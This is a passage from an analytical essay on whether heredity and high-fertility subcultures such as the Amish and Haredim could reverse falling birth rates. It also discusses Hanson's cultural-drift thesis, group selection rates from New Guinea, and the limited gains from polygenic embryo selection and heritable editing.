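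They count only women, so that one daughter per woman is replacement. Let F be the number of daughters that women in the high-fertility group have, and p the share of those daughters who keep the group's way of life. If nobody joins from outside, the group shrinks when

p × F < 1

A group with 1.2 daughters per woman has to keep at least 83% of them to avoid shrinking. With two daughters per woman it can lose half, and with three it can lose two thirds. This is why the Amish and the Haredim, who have very large families, feature so prominently in debates about the longer term.

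People may also join, so Arenberg and colleagues work through an example with movement in both directions. High-fertility women have 1.2 daughters on average, and 80% of those daughters adopt the same way of life. Low-fertility women have 0.33 daughters, 75% of whom have small families too, while the other 25% join the high-fertility group. After some generations the mix settles at about 755 high-fertility women in every 1,000. The next generation then looks like this:

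- The 755 high-fertility women have 906 daughters. Of these, 725 stay in the group and 181 leave.
- The 245 low-fertility women have 81 daughters. Of these, 61 stay low-fertility and 20 join the high-fertility group.

So 1,000 women have 987 daughters, and the population shrinks by about 1.3% per generation. This happens even though three quarters of women belong to a group with above-replacement fertility and daughters tend to resemble their mothers. A correlation between mothers and daughters is therefore not enough to predict growth. However, the population would grow if the high-fertility group kept 82% of its daughters instead of 80%.

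This two-group model describes the inheritance of a way of life better than the inheritance of genes. In the model, a woman who leaves the high-fertility group has the same chance of having a high-fertility daughter as any other low-fertility woman. If the difference were genetic, she would still carry the variants and could pass them on. The model also keeps p fixed, whereas real groups might lose their least committed members first and so become better at keeping the rest. Arenberg and colleagues answer part of this objection with further examples in which the population still shrinks when the chances vary over time or depend on how common each type is. These examples are meant only to show that decline is possible.

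They also argue that groups with high fertility don't continue to have high fertility. They used household surveys from 48 mostly developing countries, which account for nearly 45% of the world's population and 60% of its births. For each country, they compared how many children women had by age 30, across generations born from the early 1950s to the late 1980s. The number fell in all but two countries. In India, they divided women into 16 groups by region, religion, schooling and urban or rural residence, and the number fell in every group. Some of these women may only have been postponing births, but the earlier generations also had fewer children at later ages.

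In the United States, both religious and non-religious women born in the 1970s had about 20% fewer children than those born in the 1940s. The share of Americans who described themselves as religious also fell, from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019.

The surveys are less conclusive about the distant future. A fall from five children to three does not show that a group's family size will later fall below two. Very broad groups, such as rural Muslim women in southern India with some schooling, can also hide small communities whose families have stayed large. But Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find much the same in more recent data. Most of the decline has come from poor and middle-income countries, and from women with less money and schooling, whose birth rates had the most room to fall. Of the 236 country trends they estimated, 219 were downward and none was levelling off.

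### Inherited preferences against new lifestyles

Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, modelled birth rates from their original fall to a possible recovery. In their simulations, people inherit a preference for a large or a small family from their parents. Each person also has a few randomly chosen role models, and can adopt the preferred lifestyle only if at least one of them has it (Royal Society, *A fertile future?*, 2014).

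At the start of the simulation, everyone has a large family, although 80% of people would prefer a small one, according to the review of the model in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*. Once a few people have small families, others see that it is possible, small families spread quickly, and birth rates fall. But the 20% who prefer large families have more children, who inherit the preference. Over the simulation's 25 generations, fertility recovers and keeps rising.

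The timing of the recovery depends mainly on the difference in family size. Suppose that people who prefer large families have 1.5 times as many children as everyone else, and that children always share their parents' preference. That group would grow from 20% of the population to half in 3.4 generations, or about a century. If they had only 1.2 times as many children, it would take 7.6 generations, or more than 200 years.

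In a second version, people can invent new lifestyles and children sometimes disagree with their parents. Fertility again falls and then rises, but not to its original level. Kolk and colleagues conclude that low fertility can last if new lifestyles with few children keep appearing quickly. Each new lifestyle gives people another reason to have fewer children, including some whose families had resisted the previous one.

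The economist Robin Hanson doubts that a recovery is close. In *How Long Will Population Fall?*, on Overcoming Bias, he finds it suspicious that selection is supposed to become strong enough now, when it did not reverse the long declines of ancient Greece and Rome or the fall in fertility of the last few centuries. The ancient cases are hard to assess without reliable birth rates, but the modern one is a fair challenge. French birth rates had fallen permanently before 1830, about seven generations ago. At 0.3 children per generation, selection should have added about two children per woman since then.

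One possible answer is that heritability was low at first. Another is that, as in Kolk and colleagues' second version, new causes of low fertility kept appearing, such as longer schooling, better contraception and paid work for women.

Page replied to Hanson that the 2019 article was meant to correct an omission in the United Nations' method, which assumed that fertility would settle below replacement and left out a force that pushes it upwards. He agreed that it is fair to ask whether that force is strong enough to bring fertility back above replacement, and called for more research on how it interacts with culture. But he thinks anyone who predicts a long decline has to explain how culture can keep offsetting an effect that accumulates with every generation.

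That demand is reasonable, and Collins and Page's article gives a reason to think it will become harder to meet. People in rich countries already have nearly complete control over births, very few children die, and almost as many women as men have paid jobs, so these changes can't reduce family size much further. A further fall would need a new kind of influence, and Collins and Page suggest one candidate, virtual reality attractive enough to change how people spend time together. They wrote this shortly before fertility fell to record lows in the United States and the European Union, so at least one other influence seems to have remained. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick suspect modernity in general, which makes a third child expensive and reduces the drawbacks of having none. Their conjecture is vague about what might come next.

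### What would decide between rebound and decline

The two sides disagree less about the mathematics than about the numbers that go into it, and researchers can measure most of these. If heredity works as Collins and Page assume, fertility recovers when

(h²/g) × σ²/f > D

where D is how much all other causes lower the birth rate in five years. With their values the left side is 0.05, or 0.1 per decade. Ciganda and colleagues project that in 43 countries and territories with rates between 1.5 and 2.1, the average rate will fall by 0.15 between 2023 and 2038, which is also 0.1 per decade. If heredity is already adding 0.1, other causes must be taking away 0.2. They would have to weaken by half just to stop the decline.

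The heritability of family size among people born since about 1970 is probably the most useful number to have, because older estimates describe people who lived in very different conditions. Evidence from France suggests that this heritability should not be taken for granted. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* found that the link between a woman's family size and that of her parents halved between the generation of the late 1920s and that of the 1960s. Studies of other rich countries mostly found a stable or growing link, but many covered fewer generations or included women who had not finished having children. These studies do not separate the effects of upbringing and genes, so a weaker link does not prove that heritability fell, but it would slow a rebound in birth rates either way.

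Variation in family size matters as much as heritability, and it could increase even while the average falls. Suppose that 35% of women have no children, 15% have one, 35% have two and 15% have three. The average is only 1.3, but θ − f is 0.93, about 50% higher than in the earlier example, where most women had one or two. Rising childlessness would therefore strengthen selection if its causes are partly genetic. The effect would be weaker if people remain childless because they can't afford a home or find a partner, and their genes have little to do with it.

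The growth of a distinct community depends mainly on how many daughters its women have and how many of those daughters stay. Surveys of adults' own religion and their parents' can provide both numbers. Neither a high birth rate nor a low rate of leaving ensures growth by itself, because many daughters may leave or the community's families may shrink along with everyone else's.

Heredity has little influence on population forecasts for the next few decades. At Collins and Page's rate of 0.05 children per woman every five years, it would add about 0.25 by 2050, while South Korea's birth rate has fallen by about 20 times as much since 1960. Heredity could matter much more by 2100, but only if other causes stop pushing birth rates down. If they had stopped in 2024, when the European Union's rate was 1.34, heredity would bring it back to 2.1 in about 2100 at the same pace.

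## Arguments about selection between cultures over the next centuries

If birth rates stay low in most of the world, communities that keep having large families will make up a growing share of humanity, as long as enough of their children stay. Robin Hanson, who doubts that heredity will soon reverse the fall in birth rates, expects such communities to replace today's dominant civilisation within a few centuries. His candidates are the Amish, Protestant communities in North America that restrict modern technology, and the Haredim, strictly Orthodox Jews who live mostly in Israel and the United States. He argues that selection between cultures used to remove harmful norms but has become too weak to do so. He calls this problem cultural drift and regards low birth rates as one symptom of it.

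### Hanson's argument

Some habits can change one person or company at a time. Anyone can try a new recipe or accounting program, and others will copy it if it works. Robin Hanson thinks this part of culture is in excellent health. But laws and social pressure make other behaviour hard to change alone. In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he gives the example of organ sales, which he says only Iran permits, so people elsewhere can't try them and see what happens. Shared norms like this can improve through selection only if societies differ and those with worse norms shrink, disappear or copy the others.

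In *Our Big Oops* (2025), Hanson argues that such selection depends on four conditions, and that all of them have deteriorated over the past 300 years:

| Condition | Around 1700 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures | One or two hundred national cultures, under a single world elite culture |
| Selection | War, famine and epidemics destroyed weak cultures | Cultures rarely die, and differences in birth rates do most of the selecting |
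| Change in surroundings | Population doubled about every 1,000 years | The world economy doubles in less than 20 years |
| Change from within | People tried to keep their customs | Activists and youth movements try to change them |

Norms can therefore move a long way from what helps people survive and reproduce before anything corrects them. Some of this movement is random, and some may be a return to older inclinations. Hanson suspects that farming societies had to train people out of a forager's taste for leisure, travel and promiscuity, and that the training is wearing off. Low fertility is his clearest example of a harmful trend, and he also lists mental illness, drug addiction, excessive regulation and overspending on education and medicine.

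Hanson forecasts that the population will shrink and that innovation will stop because fewer people produce fewer inventions. Countries that became liberal to keep up with successful liberal neighbours will lose that reason to be liberal. Meanwhile, the Amish and Haredim will keep doubling every 20 years, as he says the early Christians did for three centuries in the Roman Empire. He expects humanity to survive, and these growing groups to become rich, form a world culture of their own and eventually drift too.

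Hanson uses examples from biology and business to argue that selection between whole groups matters. More of today's species descend from life in fragmented habitats such as reefs and rainforests than from life in large open ones, and industries with many small firms innovate more than those with a few big ones. Neither comparison is close to a test of his claim about norms. For example, an industry may have many small firms because it is young and changing quickly, in which case the innovation would explain the fragmentation.

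### How fast did selection between groups work?

The best measurements of selection between small societies come from New Guinea. Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson (1995), in *Can group-functional behaviors evolve by cultural group selection?*, collected anthropologists' records of how often clans there ceased to exist. Peter Turchin's *The New Guinea Puzzle* summarises their results. Among the Mae Enga, where about 35% of men died of causes related to war, 18% of clans disappeared in each generation of 25 years. Across the peoples they studied the rate ranged from 1.6% to 31.3%, with a median of 16.7%. (*Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective*, a review, cites the same study for a rate of 10%.)

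From these rates Soltis and colleagues estimated that a custom that benefits the group would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread by this kind of selection. The formula for a favoured gene variant shows roughly why. Let p be the share of clans with the custom, and suppose that surviving clans split to fill the places of those that disappear. In each generation the odds, p/(1 − p), multiply by

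(1 − e₁)/(1 − e₀)

where e₁ is the extinction rate of clans with the custom and e₀ that of clans without it. Suppose that the custom protects a clan completely, so that e₁ is zero, and that e₀ is the median, 16.7%. The odds then grow by 20% per generation, and the custom takes 24 generations, or 600 years, to go from 10% of clans to 90%. At the highest rate in the data it takes about 290 years, and at the lowest about 6,800. No real custom gives complete protection. One that halved the risk of extinction at the median rate would need 1,150 years.

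This supports one part of Hanson's argument and weakens another. If the conditions of life changed substantially only about once in 1,000 years, selection between groups could just about keep up. It could not keep up with an economy that doubles every 20 years, even if there were still hundreds of thousands of separate cultures fighting each other. So the loss of variety can't be the main reason selection between groups fails to correct modern norms, because selection would be too slow even without that loss.

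The figures also conflict with an estimate in Hanson's *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?*. He asked five AI models how much faster societies would correct the causes of low fertility if cultural evolution worked as well as it did until a few centuries ago. The median answer was about 5.5 times, from which he concludes that a mistake once corrected in 50 years now takes 275. The models' answers are guesses, and nothing in the New Guinea data suggests that group extinction ever corrected mistakes within 50 years, or two generations.

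It is also doubtful that the norms Hanson cares about used to face strong selection. Turchin points out that clans in New Guinea often died out but whole peoples hardly ever did, which is why the island still has more than 1,000 languages. Warring clans that speak the same language presumably share most of their norms about marriage and children, so a war between them does little to select among those norms. The same problem applies to Hanson's peasant villages. A world of about 600 million people did contain several hundred thousand villages of 1,000 people, but neighbouring villages usually had the same religion, the same landlords and much the same family customs.

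Selection on larger groups was stronger in some places. Turchin contrasts New Guinea with the Eurasian steppe, where Iranian-speaking, Turkic and Mongolic peoples and finally the Russians spread over thousands of kilometres. *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation* (Richerson, Boyd and Henrich, 2002) describes a smaller case. The Nuer and the Dinka, cattle herders in southern Sudan, had different rules about the payments a groom's family makes to the bride's. The Nuer rules held larger tribes together, so the Nuer could field more fighters, and in the 19th and early 20th centuries they expanded rapidly into Dinka territory.

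In both New Guinea and Sudan, most of the losers survived. Beaten clans scattered and joined other groups, and many Dinka became Nuer. Richerson and colleagues explain that selection between groups then has little effect on genes, because the refugees take their genes with them and the groups become genetically more alike. Culture can still change, because the refugees learn their hosts' customs. However, the New Guinea records contain little about the winning clans' customs, so they show how fast selection could work but not what it favoured.

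### Have cultures become too similar?

Selection also needs differences to work on. Population geneticists measure them with F_ST, the share of all variation that lies between groups rather than within them. For a custom that a person either has or lacks, and two groups of equal size,

F_ST = var(p)/(p̄(1 − p̄))

where p is the share of people in a group who have the custom and p̄ is the average of the two groups. If 64% of people in one country and 36% in its neighbour agree with some statement, F_ST is 0.08. If the shares are 53.5% and 46.5%, it is only 0.005.

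Those are about the average values that Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath reported in 2009 for culture and genes respectively. According to Discover's *Unitary mindfulness in collective action*, they used the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs and attitudes, to measure cultural differences between neighbouring nations, then compared these with the genetic differences. A later study, *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, surveyed 759 people on 49 cultural traits. F_ST ranged from 0.087 to 0.215 between ethnic groups, but only from 0.002 to 0.058 between clans or territorial sections of the same people. This fits Turchin's point that wars between clans do little to test a people's shared norms.

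F_ST matters most for behaviour that helps the group but harms the individual. In large groups F_ST approximately equals relatedness, r, so such behaviour can spread roughly when the benefit to the group is more than 1/r times the individual's loss. The benefit has to be about 12 times the loss if F_ST is 0.08, and 200 times if it is 0.005. This rule assumes that each person's contribution adds to everyone else's. As the title of *Why cultural distance can promote – or impede – group-beneficial outcomes* indicates, differences between groups don't always help.

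Neighbouring countries still differ in what people believe, so "monoculture" is an exaggeration for the world's population as a whole. Hanson would answer that he means elites, who in his experience behave alike everywhere, and that many visible differences have no bearing on survival. His example is that *Star Trek* fans and *Star Wars* fans have equally few children. One survey also can't show whether cultural variety has fallen since 1700, though it very probably has. The evidence on fertility, at least, favours him. The regions of Europe that adopted small families late ended up with the same low birth rates as the rest, and many middle-income countries now have similarly low rates.

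### Copying speeds everything up

A group can change its norms without dying out. The review *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* lists four ways a norm can spread between groups: conquest, faster population growth, copying, and migration into successful groups. Only conquest and faster population growth require any group to lose land or leave fewer descendants.

Boyd and Richerson's *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* models how norms spread when groups copy their neighbours. In the model, many groups are stuck with a norm that serves them badly, and nobody gains by abandoning it alone. One group has a better norm, and its members are visibly better off. People in neighbouring groups imitate them, and once enough have done so, the pressure to conform starts to favour the new norm, which then spreads to the next group. A blog post, *Boyd and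 Richerson's group selection*, asks whether this counts as group selection, since the norm seems to need some advantage for individuals in order to spread within each new group. Copying can be much faster than the extinction of groups. If it raised the odds that a group has the norm by 5% a year, an illustrative figure, the norm would go from 10% of groups to 90% in 90 years, compared with 600 years through extinction, and Japan adopted industry in less than 90 years.

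Copying is therefore the best reason to think that societies can still correct their mistakes. But people copy those who look successful, who may not have many descendants. French couples in 1850 and the heroines of Brazilian soap operas, for example, were people others wanted to imitate, and they had small families. Hanson similarly writes that people still imitate the world's elites, but that the marks of high status have themselves become harmful.

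Birth rates have fallen almost everywhere, which raises a doubt about the word "drift", because random changes in norms should raise them in some countries and lower them in others. Hanson acknowledges the puzzle and says it led him from fertility to culture. The return to forager habits that he proposes would explain why birth rates fell so widely. So would nine other causes he lists, including contraception, pensions and long education, which he describes as old habits misfiring in new conditions. But Boyd and Richerson's older explanation, that people imitate influential people even when those people have few children, does not require selection to have weakened. If that is the main cause, more separate cultures would help only if they also copied each other less.

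### What doubling every 20 years implies

Hanson puts the number of Amish at about 400,000. If that number doubles every 20 years, it will reach 12.8 million in a century, 410 million in two centuries and 13 billion in three. Hanson says the Amish would become dominant in another couple of centuries, which is a little early if the rest of the world stays near the 10.2 billion that the United Nations expects for 2100. If the rest of the world instead shrinks from 10 billion by a quarter in each generation, the Amish overtake it after about 225 years, when both populations are roughly a billion.

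The Haredim start from a higher number. Israel had about 1.4 million in 2024, around 14% of its population, up from 750,000 in 2009, according to the Israel Democracy Institute. At that rate they double about every 17 years. Hanson states in *Four Culture Fixes* that both groups have doubled every 20 years for over a century, but this can't be right for the Haredim. The Holocaust destroyed most of their communities in Europe, and in the decades before it a great many young Jews from strictly observant homes had become secular.

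Small changes in behaviour make an enormous difference over such long periods. If women have F daughters each and a share p of them stay, then with generations of 28 years the group's doubling time is

28 × ln 2/ln(pF) years

Six children per woman, or three daughters, and a retention rate of 85% are roughly what researchers usually report for the Amish, and they give almost exactly the growth that Hanson assumes. Other combinations, starting from 400,000 people, give very different results:

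| Daughters per woman | Share who stay | Doubling time | Population after 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 85% | 21 years | 320 million |
| 3 | 70% | 26 years | 80 million |
| 2 | 85% | 37 years | 18 million |
| 2 | 70% | 58 years | 4.4 million |
| 1.5 | 85% | 80 years | 2.3 million |
| 1.5 | 70% | about 400 years | 570,000 |

A community in which women have four children each would seem unusually fertile today. But if 70% of those children stayed in the community, it would still be smaller after 200 years than Ireland or New Zealand is now.

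Hanson's forecast neglects the people who leave. Suppose that Amish women keep having three daughters each and 85% of those daughters stay Amish, while other women have 0.75 daughters each. In every generation 15% of Amish children join the outside world, so the proportions eventually settle at 80% Amish and 20% others. With 70% retention, the others would be 40%. In a world of several billion people, even 20% is more than enough to support universities, laboratories and an opposition party, although the majority might not permit them.

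### Upbringing explains most of this growth

Amish and Haredi populations grow through reproduction, so their growth resembles genetic evolution more than most cultural change does, but the inheritance is still mainly cultural. Children grow up speaking the community's language, attend its schools and marry its members, and a baby adopted into an Amish family would very likely learn the same way of life. Large families set these groups apart only after the people around them began having fewer children. Rural Americans in general had similar numbers of children in the early 19th century.

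Genes could influence who stays in a community. If people who leave are by temperament more restless or less devout, and these traits are partly heritable, each generation of departures makes the remaining community slightly more inclined to stay. The breeder's equation gives a possible size for this effect. Suppose the 15% with the weakest disposition to stay leave in the first generation, and the heritability of this disposition is 0.3. Those who stay are then 0.27 SD above the average, and the next generation's average rises by 0.08 SD. If the outside world remained equally tempting, the share who leave would fall from 15% to about 8.5% after five generations.

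That would be fast genetic change, about three times as fast per generation as the measured fall in Iceland's schooling score. But it would shorten the doubling time only from 21 years to 19, because most children already stay. If women had two daughters instead of three, the doubling time would lengthen to 37 years, and customs can change that much within a generation or two. The genetic estimate is also close to an upper limit, because people leave for many reasons unrelated to temperament, such as a dispute with a bishop or the price of farmland.

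### Will these groups keep growing?

Nobody can confidently extrapolate a growth rate over ten or more doublings. Hanson replies that the Amish have already kept up their growth rate for more than a century, through the arrival of cars, television and the internet. That is impressive, but throughout that time they were a tiny minority that could buy land and move to new districts whenever they ran out of room. Haredi birth rates in Israel are still very high, but they have fallen from about 7.5 children per woman in the early 2000s to around 6.4, which shows that the rate isn't fixed.

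The comparison with Rome is even weaker, because early Christianity grew largely by converting neighbours, while few outsiders become Amish. Conversion is a fast, horizontal form of transmission, and today it mostly draws people out of groups like the Amish.

These groups also depend on the society around them. The Amish sell to outsiders, use outside hospitals and rely on the government for defence. In Israel, many Haredi men study religious texts full time instead of taking paid work, supported by their wives' earnings and by the state. When Haredim are 14% of the population, there are six other Israelis for each of them, but at 50% there would be only one. Long before that, either the men would have to learn the skills employers want and take jobs, or their families would become poorer. Either change could affect how many children they have or how many of those children stay in the community.

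Hanson agrees that growing groups will change, but he expects this to happen after their victory rather than before it. He notes that the Amish already accept technology when it is useful and does little harm to the community. They might adapt to running hospitals and armies in the same careful way, but they have never had to, so we can't tell from their history. Hanson also admits that they need the majority's tolerance. If the majority feared being outnumbered, the state could require Amish children to attend its schools, and losing control of schooling is probably the greatest threat to the Amish retention rate of 85%.

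### Could people correct harmful norms on purpose?

People could notice that a norm is harmful and change it, rather than wait for one culture to replace another. Hanson thinks this works well when results are easy to see. *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* gives the example of fishing, where anyone can see who catches the most and copy their methods. This matches Currie and Mace's finding that roofing materials change less often than household arrangements, whose effects are harder to judge. The benefits and harms of a norm about careers or marriage may take three generations to appear, by which time much else has changed too.

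He is also sceptical about the people who try. Reformers and youth movements usually act on moral principles rather than on evidence about which norms will last. In his informal surveys of past conflicts between young and old, the young won at least three quarters of the time. He considers the changes they make more or less random with respect to survival and reproduction.

This seems too pessimistic in general. Governments and reformers have deliberately spread vaccination, sewers and compulsory schooling, which greatly reduced child mortality. His scepticism is better supported on birth rates. Many rich countries have recognised the problem for decades and spent heavily on family benefits, but none has brought fertility back to replacement level for long by doing so.

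Hanson himself hasn't given up on deliberate correction. *Four Culture Fixes* describes the options he takes seriously:

- Found new insular, fertile communities that keep more of what he values in the present culture. Very few such attempts succeed, and most that do are religious.
- Let profit-making firms run things that the law now keeps from them, including governments, and pay parents to raise children who will be productive. Competition still works well between firms, in his view.
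- Measure how much influence each group of people has had on the world after a century or two, through both descendants and ideas. Traders would bet on the result in advance, and the prices would reward or punish leaders today.
- Adopt an inspiring goal that a declining civilisation could not reach, such as a million people living in space, and use similar markets to judge which policies bring it closer.

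Traders who bet on events two centuries away will be dead before anyone pays out. They could still profit by selling their bets to someone else, but then traders would be predicting one another's opinions for generations before the outcome was known. Hanson concedes that few people are keen on any of this. In October 2026 he warned in *Overcoming Bias* that without new ways to drive adaptation, civilisations "may keep falling and rising indefinitely".

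### Is "adaptive" the same as good?

A reader commenting on *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?* asked why Hanson was worried. If some groups with high birth rates outcompete the rest, the reader argued, cultural evolution is working as Hanson says it should.

Hanson argues that people who want to achieve something through distant descendants need to have such descendants, so whatever they value has to be part of a culture that lasts. He doesn't claim that whatever survives is good. He describes the Amish as kind and reliable, but says their culture has no place for open intellectual inquiry, which he values most. He also expects the world to lose democracy, gender equality and legal due process, at least for a while, as a result of their success.

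That is sound, but only for people with goals of that sort. Someone who cares mainly about the welfare of people alive in the next hundred years can accept a norm that dies out later. It also doesn't follow that a society should become more adaptive in every respect. Slavery and conquest helped many societies expand, but hardly anyone would want them back for that reason. Hanson's fear that a particular set of values will disappear is easier to defend than his general preference for adaptive norms, because it doesn't require anyone to approve of the cultures that win.

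### Two opposite fears

In articles from 2021 and 2025, Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood argue that culture is gradually replacing genes as the main form of human inheritance. Culture adapts faster than genes do, so it tends to solve problems before natural selection can. Spectacles, for instance, remove most of the disadvantage of bad eyesight, and so most of the selection against the genes involved. Many of the most useful solutions, such as hospitals and legal systems, belong to groups rather than individuals. Waring and Wood therefore suggest that human societies may be becoming evolutionary units, somewhat as single cells once combined into animals.

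Hanson would accept that culture has the greater power to adapt. But societies can evolve as units only if there are many of them and some fail, and he thinks those conditions have disappeared. The decline in birth rates is a problem for both views. It shows that culture can overpower genetic selection for two centuries, as Waring and Wood would expect, but also that faster inheritance doesn't guarantee a better fit between behaviour and reproduction. Waring and Wood's thesis is about a very long transition, so it doesn't help much to predict which societies will be large in 2300.

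In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that we can't assume evolution leads towards things worth having. He thinks human desires are badly out of step with natural selection because technology has changed the conditions of life much faster than biological evolution could adapt those desires. Because human DNA changes slowly, his scenarios for the future instead involve minds running on computers, which could be copied quickly and would compete for work. Those that spent time on play, art or friendship might lose to those that only worked. In the worst case, the winners would have no conscious experience, and a rich and complex economy would continue with nobody to enjoy the results.

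Bostrom warns that ways of life could win out by giving up everything valuable. No single actor could prevent this by abstaining, because others would outcompete it. He concludes that under some conditions the only remedy would be worldwide coordination strong enough to tax or restrict such ways of life. He calls a world with a single decision-making body at the top a singleton. Hanson fears almost the reverse, a world so uniform that its errors spread everywhere and no rival culture survives to reveal them. A singleton could stop the competition Bostrom describes, but it would also remove much of the variety that Hanson thinks cultural evolution needs.

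## Embryo selection, gene editing and AI as new influences on both processes

Culture changes faster than genes mainly because people don't have to wait a generation to learn from one another. New technology could affect both processes. Fertility clinics already let some parents choose which embryo to implant, and scientists have calculated what might happen if doctors could edit an embryo's DNA in many places at once. People have also started to pick up words and ideas from chatbots.

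### Choosing between embryos

In in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body and transfer one or more of the resulting embryos to the womb. Clinics have long tested embryos for diseases caused by a single gene, such as cystic fibrosis. Some companies now also calculate polygenic scores for embryos, so that parents can choose the one with the best score for a disease or a trait. Compared with choosing an embryo at random, the average gain in SDs of the trait is

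gain = E(n) × 0.7 × r

E(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. The factor of 0.7 is approximately √½, because siblings' scores have half the variance of scores in the whole population. The last factor, r, is the score's accuracy within families. If one sibling's score is 1 SD higher than another's, that sibling's trait is on average r SDs higher.

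Selecting the best of ten embryos with a predictor whose accuracy is 0.3 gives a gain of about 0.33 SD, or 5 IQ points. Doubling that gain would take hundreds of embryos, because each extra embryo is less likely than the one before to beat all the others.

Choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would raise a child's polygenic score by about 1.1 SD, much more than it would raise the trait itself. In West Eurasia, the score for intelligence tests took 10,000 years to rise by 0.74 SD. So in the families that use it, embryo selection could change a score more in one generation than natural selection has since the start of farming.

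### How accurate the scores are

Shulman and Bostrom (2014) made the best-known early estimate in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*. They calculated that choosing the best of ten embryos would raise IQ by about 11.5 points, assuming an ideal genetic score that captured all additive genetic effects (a correlation with IQ of about 0.7). They still expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years.

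Real polygenic scores are much less accurate. *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) estimated that selecting embryos with the scores available at the time would produce an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points or 2.5 cm of height. It also found that in large families with adult children, the child with the highest score for height was usually not the tallest.

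Polygenic scores have improved since then, but they are much less accurate within families. Lin (2026), in *What do polygenic scores really predict?*, describes a study of British twins aged 7 to 26. Scores can explain up to 18% of the differences in cognitive and educational results between unrelated people (a correlation of 0.42). On average, about half of the prediction came from differences between families, such as wealth, which can't help parents choose between their own embryos. If that halves the correlation, it falls to about 0.21.

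*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a newsletter article, gives a similar figure for IQ and estimates that a score built from common variants could explain at most 14% of the variance in IQ once family background is excluded, so r could not exceed 0.37. This ceiling may be somewhat too low, because short or unreliable tests make a score look less accurate than it is. The table applies the formula to each of these values.

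| Accuracy within families (r) | 2 embryos | 5 embryos | 10 embryos | 100 embryos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 (implied by the twin study) | 1.3 points | 2.6 | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| 0.30 (illustration) | 1.8 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 8.0 |
| 0.37 (estimated ceiling) | 2.2 | 4.6 | 6.0 | 9.8 |
| 0.71 (Shulman and Bostrom's ideal score) | 4.2 | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

Most couples would be towards the left of the table. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine's *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026) warns that IVF often produces too few embryos for ranking to make much difference, and sometimes only one. The chosen embryo may also fail to develop. *PEStimate*, an online calculator for disease risks, allows for this and shows that earlier estimates of the benefit were too high. If each of ten embryos has a 50% chance of leading to a birth, parents are effectively choosing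 from about five, and the 5-point gain in the example shrinks to about 3.6.

Parents may also care about more than one trait. If they give equal weight to ten unrelated scores, the gain in each falls by a factor of √10, so the 5-point gain would shrink to 1.6 points. Selecting on one trait can also shift others that depend on some of the same genes, sometimes in a direction the parents would not like.

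Reductions in disease risk can sound more impressive than they are. The society gives the example of type 1 diabetes, where selection might cut the risk by 35%, which is only 0.12 percentage points because the disease is rare. The newsletter article makes a different objection, using severe obesity, defined as a body mass index above 40. Choosing from ten embryos would lower the index by about one point on average but reduce the number of people above 40 by almost 45%. Someone with an index of 40 instead of 41 would no longer count as a case but would be hardly any healthier.

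### How many people use it

If 1% of children gained 5 points from embryo selection, the average for their generation would rise by 0.05 points, about half the decline implied by Iceland's falling schooling score over the same time. If every child gained 5 points, the genetic change would be enormous by historical standards, but still slower than the 20th century's environmental gains of more than eight points per generation.

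These are illustrations, and actual use is far below 1% of births. Axios' *Elective IVF gains traction* (2025) reports that people who could conceive naturally but choose IVF to screen their embryos are still a small share of US IVF patients. IVF accounted for about 2.5% of US births in 2022, according to the Society for Assisted Reproductive Technology. If all those parents had chosen from ten embryos with an accuracy of 0.21, the average for that year's babies would have risen by less than 0.1 points.

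But the service is spreading. ThePrint reports that in March 2026 the start-up Nucleus Genomics partnered with Indira IVF, India's largest fertility provider, which carries out nearly 42,000 IVF cycles a year. Even if every cycle produced a child, these children would make up only about 0.2% of India's roughly 23 million annual births. The scores are based mostly on data from people with European ancestry, which makes predictions for Indian families less accurate.

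### Editing many variants at once

Embryo selection can only choose between combinations of the parents' own DNA, while gene editing could add useful variants that neither parent has. In *Heritable polygenic editing*, published in *Nature* in 2025, Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues calculated how such editing might affect common diseases. They expect it to become feasible within three decades.

The model assumes that people develop a disease when their genes and circumstances together push their susceptibility past a threshold. If 10% of people develop type 2 diabetes, the threshold is 1.28 SD above average susceptibility. Changing up to ten variants reduces the share to 0.2% in the model, which would put the threshold 2.88 SD above the new average. The edits therefore lower average susceptibility by about 1.6 SD, or 0.16 SD each. Choosing among ten embryos with an accuracy of 0.3 would lower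 it by 0.33 SD.

Gene editing requires much better knowledge than embryo selection does, because many of the variants in polygenic scores are only markers for others nearby. Selection still works with markers because an embryo inherits the whole stretch of DNA, but editing only the marker has no effect. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, notes that nearly all the variants in polygenic scores lie in parts of the genome with no known function, and that scientists struggle to establish which ones are causal, even with the best current techniques.

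Mistakes would also add up. If each edit had a 95% chance of working without unintended changes, only about 60% of embryos would come through ten edits without a mistake. A variant that looks harmful today may also have an unnoticed benefit or become useful when conditions change, just as the TYK2 variant seems to have become harmful once tuberculosis was widespread. *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025), a response in the same issue of *Nature*, concludes that the technology involves considerable risk and uncertain benefits, which seems a fair assessment for the next few decades.

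The ethical dispute predates the technology. The philosopher Julian Savulescu, a co-author of the *Nature* analysis, has argued since 2001 that parents have a moral reason to choose the child who can expect the best life. Opponents answer that edited children and their descendants could not consent to the risks, and that rich families would benefit first. Biopolitical Times' *Briefly Noted*, from an advocacy group that opposes heritable editing, used the word "eugenics" in its headline about the analysis.

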